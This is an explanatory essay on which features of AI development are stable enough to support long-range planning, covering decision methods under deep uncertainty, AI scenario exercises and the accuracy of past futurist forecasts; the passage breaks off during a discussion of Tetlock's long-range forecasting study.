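# Which features of AI development are robust enough to support long-range strategic planning

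## What makes a feature of AI development robust enough to plan on

Long-range strategic planning for artificial intelligence (AI) means making commitments now whose value depends on what AI is like many years later. Governments make such commitments when they finance power plants, found regulators or sign treaties. AI companies and charitable funders make them too, through data centers and research programs. Nobody can forecast AI in detail that far ahead, but planners can ask which facts about AI development are likely to hold for as long as the plan depends on them.

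In June 2026, for example, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced a conditional commitment to lend $17.5 billion for the reactor parts that take longest to make and deliver. The money would go to five projects of two reactors each, and the government wants all ten reactors under construction by 2030. They would start to supply power in the mid-2030s, according to AP's *Trump Administration Announces $17.5 Billion in Loans* (2026), and the demand behind them comes from data centers, which house the computers that run AI. Even that date may be optimistic, because the only two large reactors the US has built from scratch in recent decades, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, were finished years late and billions of dollars over budget.

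AI models are replaced on a much shorter timescale. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and, according to its *Model deprecations*, withdrew it in June 2026, about thirteen months later. At that rate, roughly eight models could be released and withdrawn in succession between the loan announcement and the first electricity. The government estimate that AP quotes, a near tripling of data centers' share of national electricity use, extends only to 2028, but the lenders need to know whether anyone will want this much power for computing in 2036.

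### Some vocabulary, and where AI stands

Most of the AI discussed here is large language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text and then on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for comparing models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, so that it can use more computation on harder questions. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. AI research automation is the use of AI to do AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. It can speed up later progress because the improved AI can then help develop its successors.

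As of December 2026, AI can do long stretches of technical work alone, though unevenly. In one test by the research group Epoch AI, models work for weeks without help to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In another of the group's tests, models played a complicated board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. Stronger models have followed. The newest on Anthropic's list, Claude Fable 5.2, dates from November.

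### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer does not know which houses will burn down this year, but it can estimate fairly well how many will and set its premiums to match. The economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases like this, in which people can measure the chances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that risk could not be the reason because it "does not preclude perfect planning", since a firm can insure against it and count the premium as another cost. A firm cannot insure against uncertainty in this way.

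The modern term for the planner's predicament is deep uncertainty, and it is more specific than Knight's. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the think tank RAND, defined it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the right model of how the main driving forces relate to each other
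- the probabilities to attach to the variables in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

People disagree about which model of AI development is right, what numbers to put into it, and which outcomes are better. Some expect the automation of AI research to set off a rapid acceleration, while others expect scarce chips or slow experiments to hold it back. Two analysts who share a model can still differ widely on how much money will go into computing by 2035. A defense ministry that wants a military lead will rank possible futures differently from a foundation that wants to prevent accidents. Anyone can write down a probability despite these disagreements, but the other parties have no particular reason to accept it.

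Waiting for more certainty has its own risks, though people in the field have recommended it. *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (Gruetzemacher, 2018) cites advice from the year before that newcomers to AI strategy should build their skills and wait until others had untangled the research questions. But the paper compares AI strategy to climate change, a "super wicked" problem in which time is running out, no central authority exists, the people who want to end the problem are also causing it, and decision makers put short-term benefits first. Planners facing such a problem may have to act before they are certain, just as a utility that wants power in 2035 has to order the parts now, whatever it thinks of the forecasts.

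### Robust features and robust strategies

A robust feature is a fact, relation, bound or ordering about AI development that stays true across most plausible futures for as long as a plan depends on it. People often confuse robust features with robust strategies, which are courses of action a planner can choose that do acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if they are best in none.

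Regret is a standard measure of how well a strategy performs. A strategy's regret in a given future is the highest value any available strategy would have achieved in that future, minus the value the strategy itself achieves. A robust strategy has low regret in most futures, whereas a strategy tuned to a single forecast has none if the forecast comes true but may have a great deal if it doesn't. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, adds that robust plans tend to fail more gracefully. A strategy with low regret can still produce a bad result, because every available option may turn out badly.

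The reactor loans could be a tolerable strategy even if they don't rest on any robust feature of AI. If the data centers are never built, the ten reactors would still produce enough electricity for nearly 10 million homes, by the Department of Energy's estimate, and somebody would buy it. How much the government regretted the loans would then depend on price. Critics of nuclear power told AP that reactors cost too much and carry more risk than other low-carbon sources, and without the AI boom the government would have done better to finance whichever source was cheapest.

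Continued improvement in AI models may be robust enough to plan on, but putting the whole budget on today's leading company is a poor way to exploit it, because the leading model changes often. Epoch AI ranks models on an overall scale of ability, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for about a year after March 2023, while the next longest lead lasted a little over three months. In Epoch AI's table of scores, thirteen models in turn held the top place between September 2024 and June 2026.

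Uncertainty can itself be robust enough to plan on. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that states will remain unsure who is ahead, because research follows many lines, some of it is secret, and automating it with AI makes its direction harder to predict. If Drexler is right, governments can plan on the assumption that none of them can be sure of winning.

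### Five kinds of feature

A trend over time is a quantity that has moved at a fairly steady rate. For example, according to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale built from scores on many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Planners like trends because they can extend the line to a given year, such as 2030, and read off a value, but the chart doesn't show why the line should continue.

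A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how much a model's error will fall if training compute rises by a given factor. It doesn't predict when that will happen, because the relation holds whether compute grows tenfold in one year or in ten, or never grows again. To forecast a date, a planner must also project how fast compute will grow, and the forecast is no more reliable than that projection. When Epoch AI projected AI progress to 2030, it extrapolated computing, power and data and looked for bottlenecks in each before estimating what the extra inputs might achieve.

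A bound is a floor or a ceiling. None of the ten American reactors will be running before 2030, so they can't add to AI's power supply this decade, whatever anyone invents in the meantime. That ceiling is about as solid as a claim about the future of AI can be, but it is loose because it leaves open how much power AI will get from other sources. Drexler offers a floor, arguing that we can be more confident about the least that advanced AI will eventually be able to do than about what will happen next year. His argument gives no date by which AI will reach that floor.

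An ordering specifies the sequence of developments but not the time between them, which might be six months or fifteen years. Drexler expects AI to deliver provably secure software first, then ways for rival states to check each other's weapons without exposing secrets, since trustworthy checking needs trustworthy software. He expects large new manufacturing capacity later, and mass deployment of defensive systems last because it needs all the rest. Fast progress could compress the whole sequence without changing the order. The ordering is only as reliable as the dependencies behind it, and some of Drexler's are weaker than others. He puts secure software first mainly because AI is currently improving fast at coding and theorem proving, a trend that could change. His claim that large-scale deployment must wait for manufacturing capacity is much harder to dispute.

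An institutional arrangement is a rule or practice that people maintain while the underlying technology changes. A small example is Anthropic's practice of notifying customers before it retires a model. In an earlier version of its retirement page, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice, subject to a footnote. It now promises 60 days. According to the company's list of retirements, users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had about six months' notice in 2025, while every retirement announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. The practice has lasted through several generations of models, but the notice period has shrunk by two thirds. Planners who rely on institutions should expect similar changes, because the people who run an arrangement can rewrite it.

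### Five tests

Plenty of claims about AI look robust only because nobody has tried to break them. These five questions are a way of trying.

1. Has the feature held out of sample, meaning on data that nobody used to fit it? Before April 2024 the best ECI score was rising by about 8 points a year, Epoch AI estimates. An analyst who extended that line from the best model of the month, at 127.6, would have expected a score of about 145 by June 2026. The best model that June scored 162.5. The real gain was twice the predicted one, and the analyst had done nothing foolish.

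2. Has it survived a change of technical method? The break in the ECI trend roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Models without reasoning advanced by only about 6 points a year. The old trend was therefore a reasonable description of one method, and people had mistaken it for a property of AI.

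3. Does it hold under other ways of measuring? The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) at which a system succeeds half the time. That measure also sped up, but by 40% and from October 2024, where the ECI nearly doubled its pace from April. The speed-up itself looks real. Its size and its date depend on the ruler, which is presumably why Epoch AI went on to check for acceleration on four separate measures.

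4. Does it still hold once people act on it? Two ideas from economics bear on this. Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target or a means of control. If a government bought only models above a certain benchmark score, developers would train for the benchmark, and the score would no longer track the ability that the government cared about. The Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, holds that relations in past data depend on how people behaved under the old policy and may shift when the policy changes. A licensing rule for models above a set level of training compute would give developers a reason to get the same ability out of less. Officials can also invoke the point in their own favor. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that building in volume should make the new reactors "well outperform" Vogtle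 on time and cost, as AP reported. Perhaps it will. But the claim that an old record no longer applies is not yet evidence of a better one.

5. Does it last as long as the plan's lead time, the gap between committing to an action and its taking effect? The 14-point trend rests on about two years of data, and the reactors need nine or so before they deliver anything. Sixty days' notice may be enough for a small firm that has to move its software to a new model. For a utility deciding what to build, it is worth nothing.

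The tests do not apply equally to every kind of feature. A physical ceiling is not fitted to data, so the out-of-sample question hardly arises, and gaming cannot move it. An ordering has no track record until its first steps have happened, so planners have to judge it by argument. Most of the tests have answers that are matters of degree, and a trend that changes slightly under a new measure may still be good enough for a budget. The lead-time test is stricter. A planner who has a ten-year commitment but only a two-year regularity needs either a different feature or a plan that can change course.

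## How to plan when probabilities cannot be trusted

The textbook way to choose between plans is to list possible futures and assign each a probability. The planner then picks the plan with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs in each future, weighted by that future's probability. Under deep uncertainty, this method fails almost immediately because there are no agreed probabilities. Popper complains that such analysis fails exactly when planners need it most, when they have many options, the system is complex and the evidence doesn't settle the odds.

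Oil companies, armies and water agencies have developed several ways to plan without first agreeing on probabilities. These range from simple discussions among well-informed people to elaborate methods that need a computer model of the system. That requirement is a serious obstacle for AI.

### Scenario planning

Modern scenario planning goes back to Pierre Wack, who worked at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Its advocates often say that Shell's managers stayed calm during the 1970s oil crisis because they had already thought through such risks. This is a single case, and firms whose scenarios proved wrong have less reason to publicize them.

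The usual exercise begins with a decision and a date. Participants list the forces that could change how the decision turns out, then pick two that are both important and uncertain. Combining two possible outcomes for each force gives four scenarios. Participants write a story about how each scenario might come about and check how the plan would fare in it. This gives them a list of conditions under which the plan fails, without requiring them to judge which scenario is most likely.

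*Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019) describes an early attempt to do this for AI, at a workshop for eleven people in Oxford in June 2017. The group crossed the question of competition versus cooperation with the question of whether governments treat AI as a security matter. People had tended to treat these as one question. Separating them allowed for a scenario in which governments see AI as a weapon and cooperate to control it. Choosing the two questions took so long that the scenarios never got much beyond notes.

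Brundage had predicted that participants would become less sure of their own forecasts. Their average confidence barely changed, from 58.75 to 58.59 on a scale from 0 to 100, though eleven people are too few to show much. Two of them reported broader interests afterwards. Brundage also searched two influential AI policy documents of the time for one of the workshop's main concerns, that malicious or military uses would make AI a security issue. Neither document contains the word "terrorist", so participants had at least considered questions that officials had mostly overlooked.

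Two questions are few for a subject like AI, and a technique called morphological analysis can handle more. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used it. Its staff listed 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI can speed up AI research and development at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on the development of powerful models.

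Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The staff threw out combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these over several months with comments from 20 experts. An early draft assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after some experts disagreed, the staff added a second ending in which the rivalry continues. The Centre also published charts in which the compute used for the largest training run initially grows by 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, depending on the story, but the staff chose those numbers to fit the stories. They did not model the effects of any policy, and they decided against attaching likelihoods.

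The choice of which scenarios to leave out can affect which policies look robust. The Centre left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) circulate without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought worlds with misuse were more relevant to policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered the omitted worlds unlikely. That is a sensible way to make officials think about misuse. But if a government used the set to test its policy on open-weight models, restrictions would almost inevitably look robust, because the set omits every future in which openness goes well.

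A Canadian exercise made a similar choice on purpose. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which Canada's Privy Council Office held jointly with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, among them intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The organizers combined five speeds of progress, two answers on whether humans can control the systems, and three on how many developers are at the front, which gives 30 combinations. From these they took five:

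- AI stalls at roughly its present level.
- AI becomes much more capable but stays short of human level overall, and society becomes fragile.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
- A single actor controls one.
- Nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favored extreme scenarios because governments neglect them. They consider human control of superintelligence "highly unlikely", but they included a scenario with it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. These choices are reasonable if the aim is to find out what a government is unprepared for. But a strategy isn't robust just because it does well in most of the five scenarios. Three of them have superintelligence by 2030, so the count mostly reflects what the organizers wanted people to discuss. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office,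 adds four more scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026) and describes them as tools for questioning assumptions, not predictions.

Scenarios can also go stale. According to Popper, all the armed services at the Pentagon have to negotiate and approve an official set of planning scenarios, and then nobody wants to reopen it because a new scenario might make some service's favorite program look bad. Any uncertainty left out of the set drops out of the discussion, which defeats the purpose of using scenarios. AI scenarios become outdated faster than military ones. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios account for events only up to April 2025, and the Centre warned that even a month or two could change the picture substantially.

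### Assumption-based planning

Scenario planners consider possible futures before they make a plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that starts with an existing plan and works out what has to be true for it to work. Researchers at RAND developed it for the US Army, which was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. The method has five steps, which the reactor loans from the previous section can illustrate.

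1. Find the important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if the planner would have to change the plan significantly without it. The loans assume that someone will want large amounts of steady power for computing in 2036.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. The planner looks for plausible events within the planning period that would break each assumption, such as a collapse in AI investment or chips that need far less power. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, the book-length version of 2002, calls the assumptions that matter most "load-bearing" and "vulnerable".
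3. Define signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption getting weaker or stronger. Data center companies backing out of contracts to buy electricity would be one.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true (or to break it, if that would be better). The government could insist on long-term purchase contracts before it pays out the money.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The government could favor sites from which the grid can carry the power to cities.

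Hedging takes the most imagination. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to invent a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed, and then to replan from scratch for that world. During the exercise, planners treat the failure as certain, although it is only possible, and look for steps worth taking today.

The method identifies which features of AI development must be robust for a given plan to work. That list is usually much shorter than a list of everything uncertain about AI, but the method doesn't establish which features are in fact robust.

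The method has a weakness that matters particularly for AI. Dewar and colleagues warn that signposts must be unambiguous and impossible to fake, but the companies that make the strongest AI models hold much of the evidence about them and have a financial interest in how governments interpret it. Dewar and colleagues also concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and the Army did. This is rather weak evidence, because people can find a method useful and still plan badly.

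### A choice between three strategies

Neither method tells a planner how to choose when one strategy does better in some futures and another does better in others. Suppose a government has to set a ten-year AI budget and considers three futures: fast progress, steady progress and a stall. Strategy A is to build huge computing centers immediately. Strategy B is to help ordinary firms use existing AI. Strategy C is to keep options open by buying land and grid connections, training staff and doing a little of both A and B. The payoffs below are invented and in arbitrary units.

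| Strategy | Fast progress | Steady progress | Stall | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build big now | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| B: spread existing AI | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| C: keep options open | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A planner following the most cautious rule compares only the worst payoff of each strategy and chooses the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. A and B can both yield 0, while C never yields less than 5, so the planner chooses C.

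The best available payoff is 8 with fast progress, 6 with steady progress and 9 in a stall, so the regrets are 0, 2 and 9 for A; 8, 0 and 0 for B; and 3, 1 and 4 for C. Under the minimax regret rule, the planner chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 9 for A, 8 for B and 4 for C, so the planner chooses C again.

The option with the highest expected value depends heavily on whose probabilities are used. An analyst who gives fast progress 50%, steady progress 30% and a stall 20% gets 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 5.2 for A, 3.6 for B and 5 for C, and recommends A. If a colleague moves ten percentage points from fast to steady progress, A drops to 4.8, B rises to 4.2, C stays at 5, and the recommendation changes to C. A third analyst, who puts a stall at 40%, steady progress at 40% and fast progress at 20%, gets 6 for B and recommends that. None of these views is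 eccentric. With equal probabilities for all three futures, B and C tie at 5.

Now suppose the government finds good reason to rule out a stall but still can't say whether progress will be fast or steady. The best available payoffs are now 8 and 6, and the largest regrets become 2 for A, 8 for B and 3 for C. Under minimax regret, the government switches to A, the biggest and least flexible commitment on the list. A reliable lower bound on progress has changed the decision, even though it gives no dates.

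Ruling out a stall doesn't change every planner's decision. The worst payoffs are then 4 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C, so a planner who goes by the worst case still chooses C and gains nothing. A planner who uses expected value gains the most. Without a stall, A has the highest expected value whenever the chance of fast progress is above one in four, and the three analysts can probably agree that it is, even if they agree on little else. The value of a robust feature therefore depends on the planner's decision rule as well as on the feature.

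### Robust decision making

Real choices involve dozens of uncertain quantities, too many for anyone to fill in the table by hand, so robust decision making uses a computer to do it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents the method as an alternative to using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing power is used to improve decisions rather than predictions.

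The analysts start with the uncertain quantities that the planner can't control, the available strategies, a model that connects the two, and a measure of success. They pick a range for each uncertain quantity, draw hundreds or thousands of combinations from those ranges, and compute how every strategy performs in each one. They draw a combination to find out what would happen in it, not because they think it is likely.

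The analysts then look for a pattern in the failures. Suppose that a public computing center loses money in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. A search algorithm looks for a simple description that covers as many failures and as few successes as possible. It might find that 160 of the failures are among the 240 futures in which demand grows by less than 10% a year and the price of computing halves every two years. This description covers 80% of the failures, and two thirds of the futures that fit it are failures. The officials can now focus their debate on whether slow demand growth and rapidly falling prices might occur together, and they can redesign the center to guard against that combination. The analysts then test the new design in the same futures to show the officials how much the extra protection costs.

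They again end up with a scenario, but they write it last, about the particular strategy's weak points, whereas a scenario planner writes the stories first and tests the plan afterwards.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies the approach to long-term water planning and climate policy, and *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) restates the case for using it in climate work. Analysts in those fields can start from models of rivers and the climate based on well-understood physics, but AI has no comparable model. The Oxford and Ottawa exercises were workshops, and the Centre for Future Generations relied on judgment and added numbers to illustrate it. None of the three simulated the effects of a policy.

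Separately from the workshop, Brundage tried to build a simulation with the engineer David Kristoffersson. In it, AI developers with different abilities share their research or keep it secret, and the model tracks what each ends up with. They ran into trouble with basic questions, such as what ability two developers rated 10 and 20 would have after telling each other everything. It would hardly be 30, because much of their knowledge overlaps and some of it is of no use without the other's staff and hardware. Brundage found no rule for this in the literature, so he had to make up several possible ones. In many runs the developers' abilities rose to absurd levels, and he never finished the model or drew recommendations from it. He still thought it worth the effort, because it showed him how little anyone had specified about the effects of openness in AI research.

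Supporters of exploratory modeling want to try again on a larger scale. They propose simulating how governments, AI companies and users respond to each other across tens of thousands of futures, so that think tanks can see where their proposals fail. One supporter who surveyed the field in 2026 knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The idea is worth trying, but the number of futures is a poor guide to the range of possibilities a model covers. If every run uses the same wrong rule for how research spreads between companies, the model tests proposals only in futures where that rule holds.

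### Changing course at signposts

Planners who can't choose the right plan in advance can still decide in advance what would justify changing it. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method from Dutch water management, is a procedure for doing this. In 2006 Dutch scientists published new national climate scenarios, and officials had to revise the plans and regulations based on the old ones. The government wanted a way of planning that depended less on any particular set of scenarios.

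The planners therefore start by working out the conditions under which each possible action would stop doing its job, which they call its adaptation tipping point. One flood defense might cope with a sea-level rise of one meter, and a more expensive one with two. Those figures hold whichever climate scenario turns out to be right. The planners then use the scenarios to estimate when the sea will reach each level. Scaling laws are similarly attractive because they don't specify dates either.

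A teaching example uses an invented river, the Waas. Low water stops the boats for 29 days in an average year, and the planners want no more than about seven. They run the river through three climate scenarios up to 2100, first without new measures and then with each possible measure, to see when it would miss the target. Then they draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, with stations where they can switch from one measure to another. Some switches are impossible or very expensive because an early measure gets in the way of a later one. The finished plan lists what to do now, which later options to protect, what to monitor, and which readings will trigger the next step. The Dutch national programme for flood protection and water supply, the Delta Programme, has adopted the method, and flood managers in New Zealand have also used it.

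If the current measure will fail in year T and its replacement takes L years to get working, the trigger has to go off before year T − L. For a reactor, L is about nine. The numbers officials care about most are often bad triggers because they depend on rare extremes. A count of disastrous floods may stay at zero for decades and then jump, far too late to build a dike. A count of AI disasters would have the same problem. A trigger that goes off too easily is also bad, because each false alarm wastes money and damages credibility.

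Adaptive planning suits AI less well than it suits flood control. Sea level rises slowly and publicly, while AI companies and governments can keep their latest progress secret, so planners may not see a signpost until they already need to act. They then have to prepare for several futures, most of which will never happen, and this removes much of the saving that made the method attractive. It works best when planners can respond quickly or when what they monitor is hard to hide, such as the construction of a power plant.

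### The quarrel over probabilities

All of these methods depend on which futures the planner includes. In the three-strategy example, a planner using minimax regret chooses C if the table includes a stall and A if it doesn't, regardless of whether the chance of a stall is one in two or one in a million. The planner still has to judge probability when deciding which columns to keep, but only as a crude yes or no. Staff at the Centre for Future Generations did the same when they discarded combinations as "implausible".

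The list of strategies also affects the choice. Suppose we take the version without a stall, in which the planner chooses A, and add a strategy D that pays 0 with fast progress and 9 with steady progress. D's largest regret is 8, so nobody who follows the rule would pick it. But it raises the best available payoff with steady progress from 6 to 9. The largest regret is now 5 for A and 4 for C, so adding D makes the planner switch from A to C.

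Defenders reply that a planner should publish the list of futures and rerun the analysis with others added, which takes little work once a model exists. The Centre published its factors and its reasons for dropping combinations, so readers can see where they disagree. This approach deals fairly well with bias, but like every other method, it can't help with futures that nobody has thought of.

Keeping options open also costs money, and rules that focus on bad outcomes can lead a planner to spend too much on it. In the example, C gives up 3 units if progress is fast and 4 if it stalls. Suppose the land and the idle grid connections are so expensive that C's payoff is only 2 in every future. Its largest regret is then 7, still below B's 8 and A's 9, and its worst payoff is still the highest of the three. A planner following either rule would still choose C, although B averages 5 across the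 three futures. Practitioners of robust decision making can answer that they lay out the trade-offs and leave the choice to officials, who would surely notice a strategy that does poorly everywhere. That answer defends their practice but counts against the rules, because it means the officials are weighing how likely the bad futures are.

Bayesians, who treat a probability as a measure of how strongly a person believes something, think planners should do this weighing openly. A planner who prefers C to A is acting as if 8 times the chance of fast progress, plus 4 times the chance of steady progress, comes to less than 5. If they would deny that, their choice doesn't fit their beliefs. On this view, stating a rough probability is better than stating none, because the planner would otherwise still rely on one, but nobody could criticize it. Even people who work with scenarios use probabilities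 to persuade. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments would be irresponsible to ignore human-level AI or superintelligence even if the chance of it arriving within five years were only 5%. Their argument depends on the probability as well as the stakes, and would be much weaker if the chance were one in a billion.

Daniel Ellsberg published the classic counterexample in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than 30 are black. But the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than 30 are black, so no single probability fits both choices. Bayesians usually call this a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to prefer known odds, and say that one number can't represent the difference between knowing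 that a chance is one in three and having no idea what it is.

The Bayesian argument is hard to rebut for someone who decides alone and risks only their own money. It is weaker for a government or an international body whose members disagree, because averaging their probability estimates would produce one that none of them believes. How much weight their estimates deserve also depends on how accurate such forecasts have been.

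Imprecise probabilities are a middle position, in which the planner states a range instead of a single number and checks which conclusions hold throughout it. Suppose everyone in the group accepts that the chance of a stall is between 5% and 30%, and that fast and steady progress split the rest equally. As a stall becomes more likely, the expected value of A falls from 5.7 to 4.2 and that of B rises from 3.3 to 4.8, while C stays at 5. B is worse than C over the whole range, so the group can drop it without agreeing on a single probability. A beats C only if the chance of a stall is below one in six. A cautious group could choose C, because its lowest expected value in the range is higher than A's. Or it could spend some time and money finding out whether the chance is above or below one in six, and ignore questions about the future of AI that don't bear on that.

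## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

How much weight a planner should give a forecast for 2036 depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were over similar periods. There is little evidence on this, because few of the people who predicted the world ten or thirty years ahead made predictions that could be checked, and hardly anyone checked them. The best evidence comes from small studies of forecasts about world politics and from economic data. Almost every AI forecast that anyone has scored looked less than four years ahead.

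### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reviewed the existing studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and commissioned a new one. He concluded that he had learned very little about how far to rely on such forecasts.

Vague wording makes many old forecasts hard to check. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to arrive between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. The internet grew from thousands of users to billions over several decades, so the decade in which that forecast came true depends on how many users count as "wide access". A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is far more useful, because anyone can compare it with the actual population and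 see that it was slightly too high.

Even a precise forecast can be awkward to check if the statistics change. In 1967 a forecaster predicted that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Muehlhauser's contractors found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

Most old forecasts also come without a stated confidence. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. A score also means little without a baseline, because anyone can build a perfect record by predicting things that are almost certain, such as a world population above five billion in ten years' time. The baseline could be a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people from the same year, but it is too late to run such a poll for forecasts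 made in 1967.

Muehlhauser (2017) discusses *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, one of the century's most prominent futurists, and Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate the list, and they judged about 45% of it accurate. They gave the highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs like mining.

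Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these forecasts, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser inferred what they meant from the book's list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought everything on the main list was more likely than that. Fewer than half of those things happened, so on this reading they were badly overconfident. Without a baseline, Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether 45% was a good score.

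### The argument over futurists

The same 45% looked respectable to Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Many readers replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. To test this, he wanted forecasters who hadn't become famous by being right, so he chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked a firm called Arb Research to find the predictions in their nonfiction and score them. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, with a last column that counts every unclear case as a miss:

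| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, unclear cases left out | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of Asimov's correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 he expected that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. But he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks Heinlein did badly, while Asimov and Clarke did fairly well for people guessing off the cuff. He argues that researchers who spend thousands of hours on AI forecasts and state their probabilities should do better, and that even a 50% hit rate would be enough to take claims as large as theirs seriously.

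Dan Luu, a software engineer who scored a different group of futurists, objects that Karnofsky rounds up at every stage. Near misses are still misses, so leaving them out raises the score. Some of the unclear cases are impossible to score, so a fair figure lies somewhere between the last two columns. Arb described most of the predictions as very vague, yet it marked one passage correct even though the writer only asks whether computers would make sports less interesting.

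Luu also criticizes Karnofsky's use of a volunteer project that rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Karnofsky quoted totals of all the ratings, although the volunteers had skipped questions as they pleased. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that 3 out of 105 came out as true and 32 as false. The scoring method makes a large difference. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% on a list of predictions from Wikipedia, but Luu, who reads predictions literally and gives no credit for near misses, scored the same list at 7%.

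One reader of Karnofsky's post suspected that writers whose fiction aged badly would never have entered the "Big Three", so the sample might favor good forecasters after all. Another guessed that today's long reports would be less accurate than the novelists' predictions, because people writing such reports are partly trying to look respectable.

Karnofsky has a point that overconfidence and inaccuracy are different faults. Kahn and Wiener could have published the same list with a 45% probability for each item, and it would have been decent work. But a planner who knows only that about half of a futurist's predictions come true can't rely on any particular one. It would help to know who gets things right, and on what subjects. Luu found that people with detailed knowledge did much better than professional futurists, and gives the example of Microsoft executives writing about the internet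 in the 1990s. He admits that he picked his good forecasters from memory, so this is weak evidence.

### What specialists could see 25 years ahead

As a sideline to a larger project on political forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists for long-range forecasts in the form of numerical probabilities. He collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate the forecasts were.

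The forecasters judged how likely various countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Some were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-informed people from other fields. They all spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, and countries where change was conceivable, to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success. Over 25 years, countries tested and declared nuclear weapons in 5 of 42 cases, and borders changed in 9 of 40.

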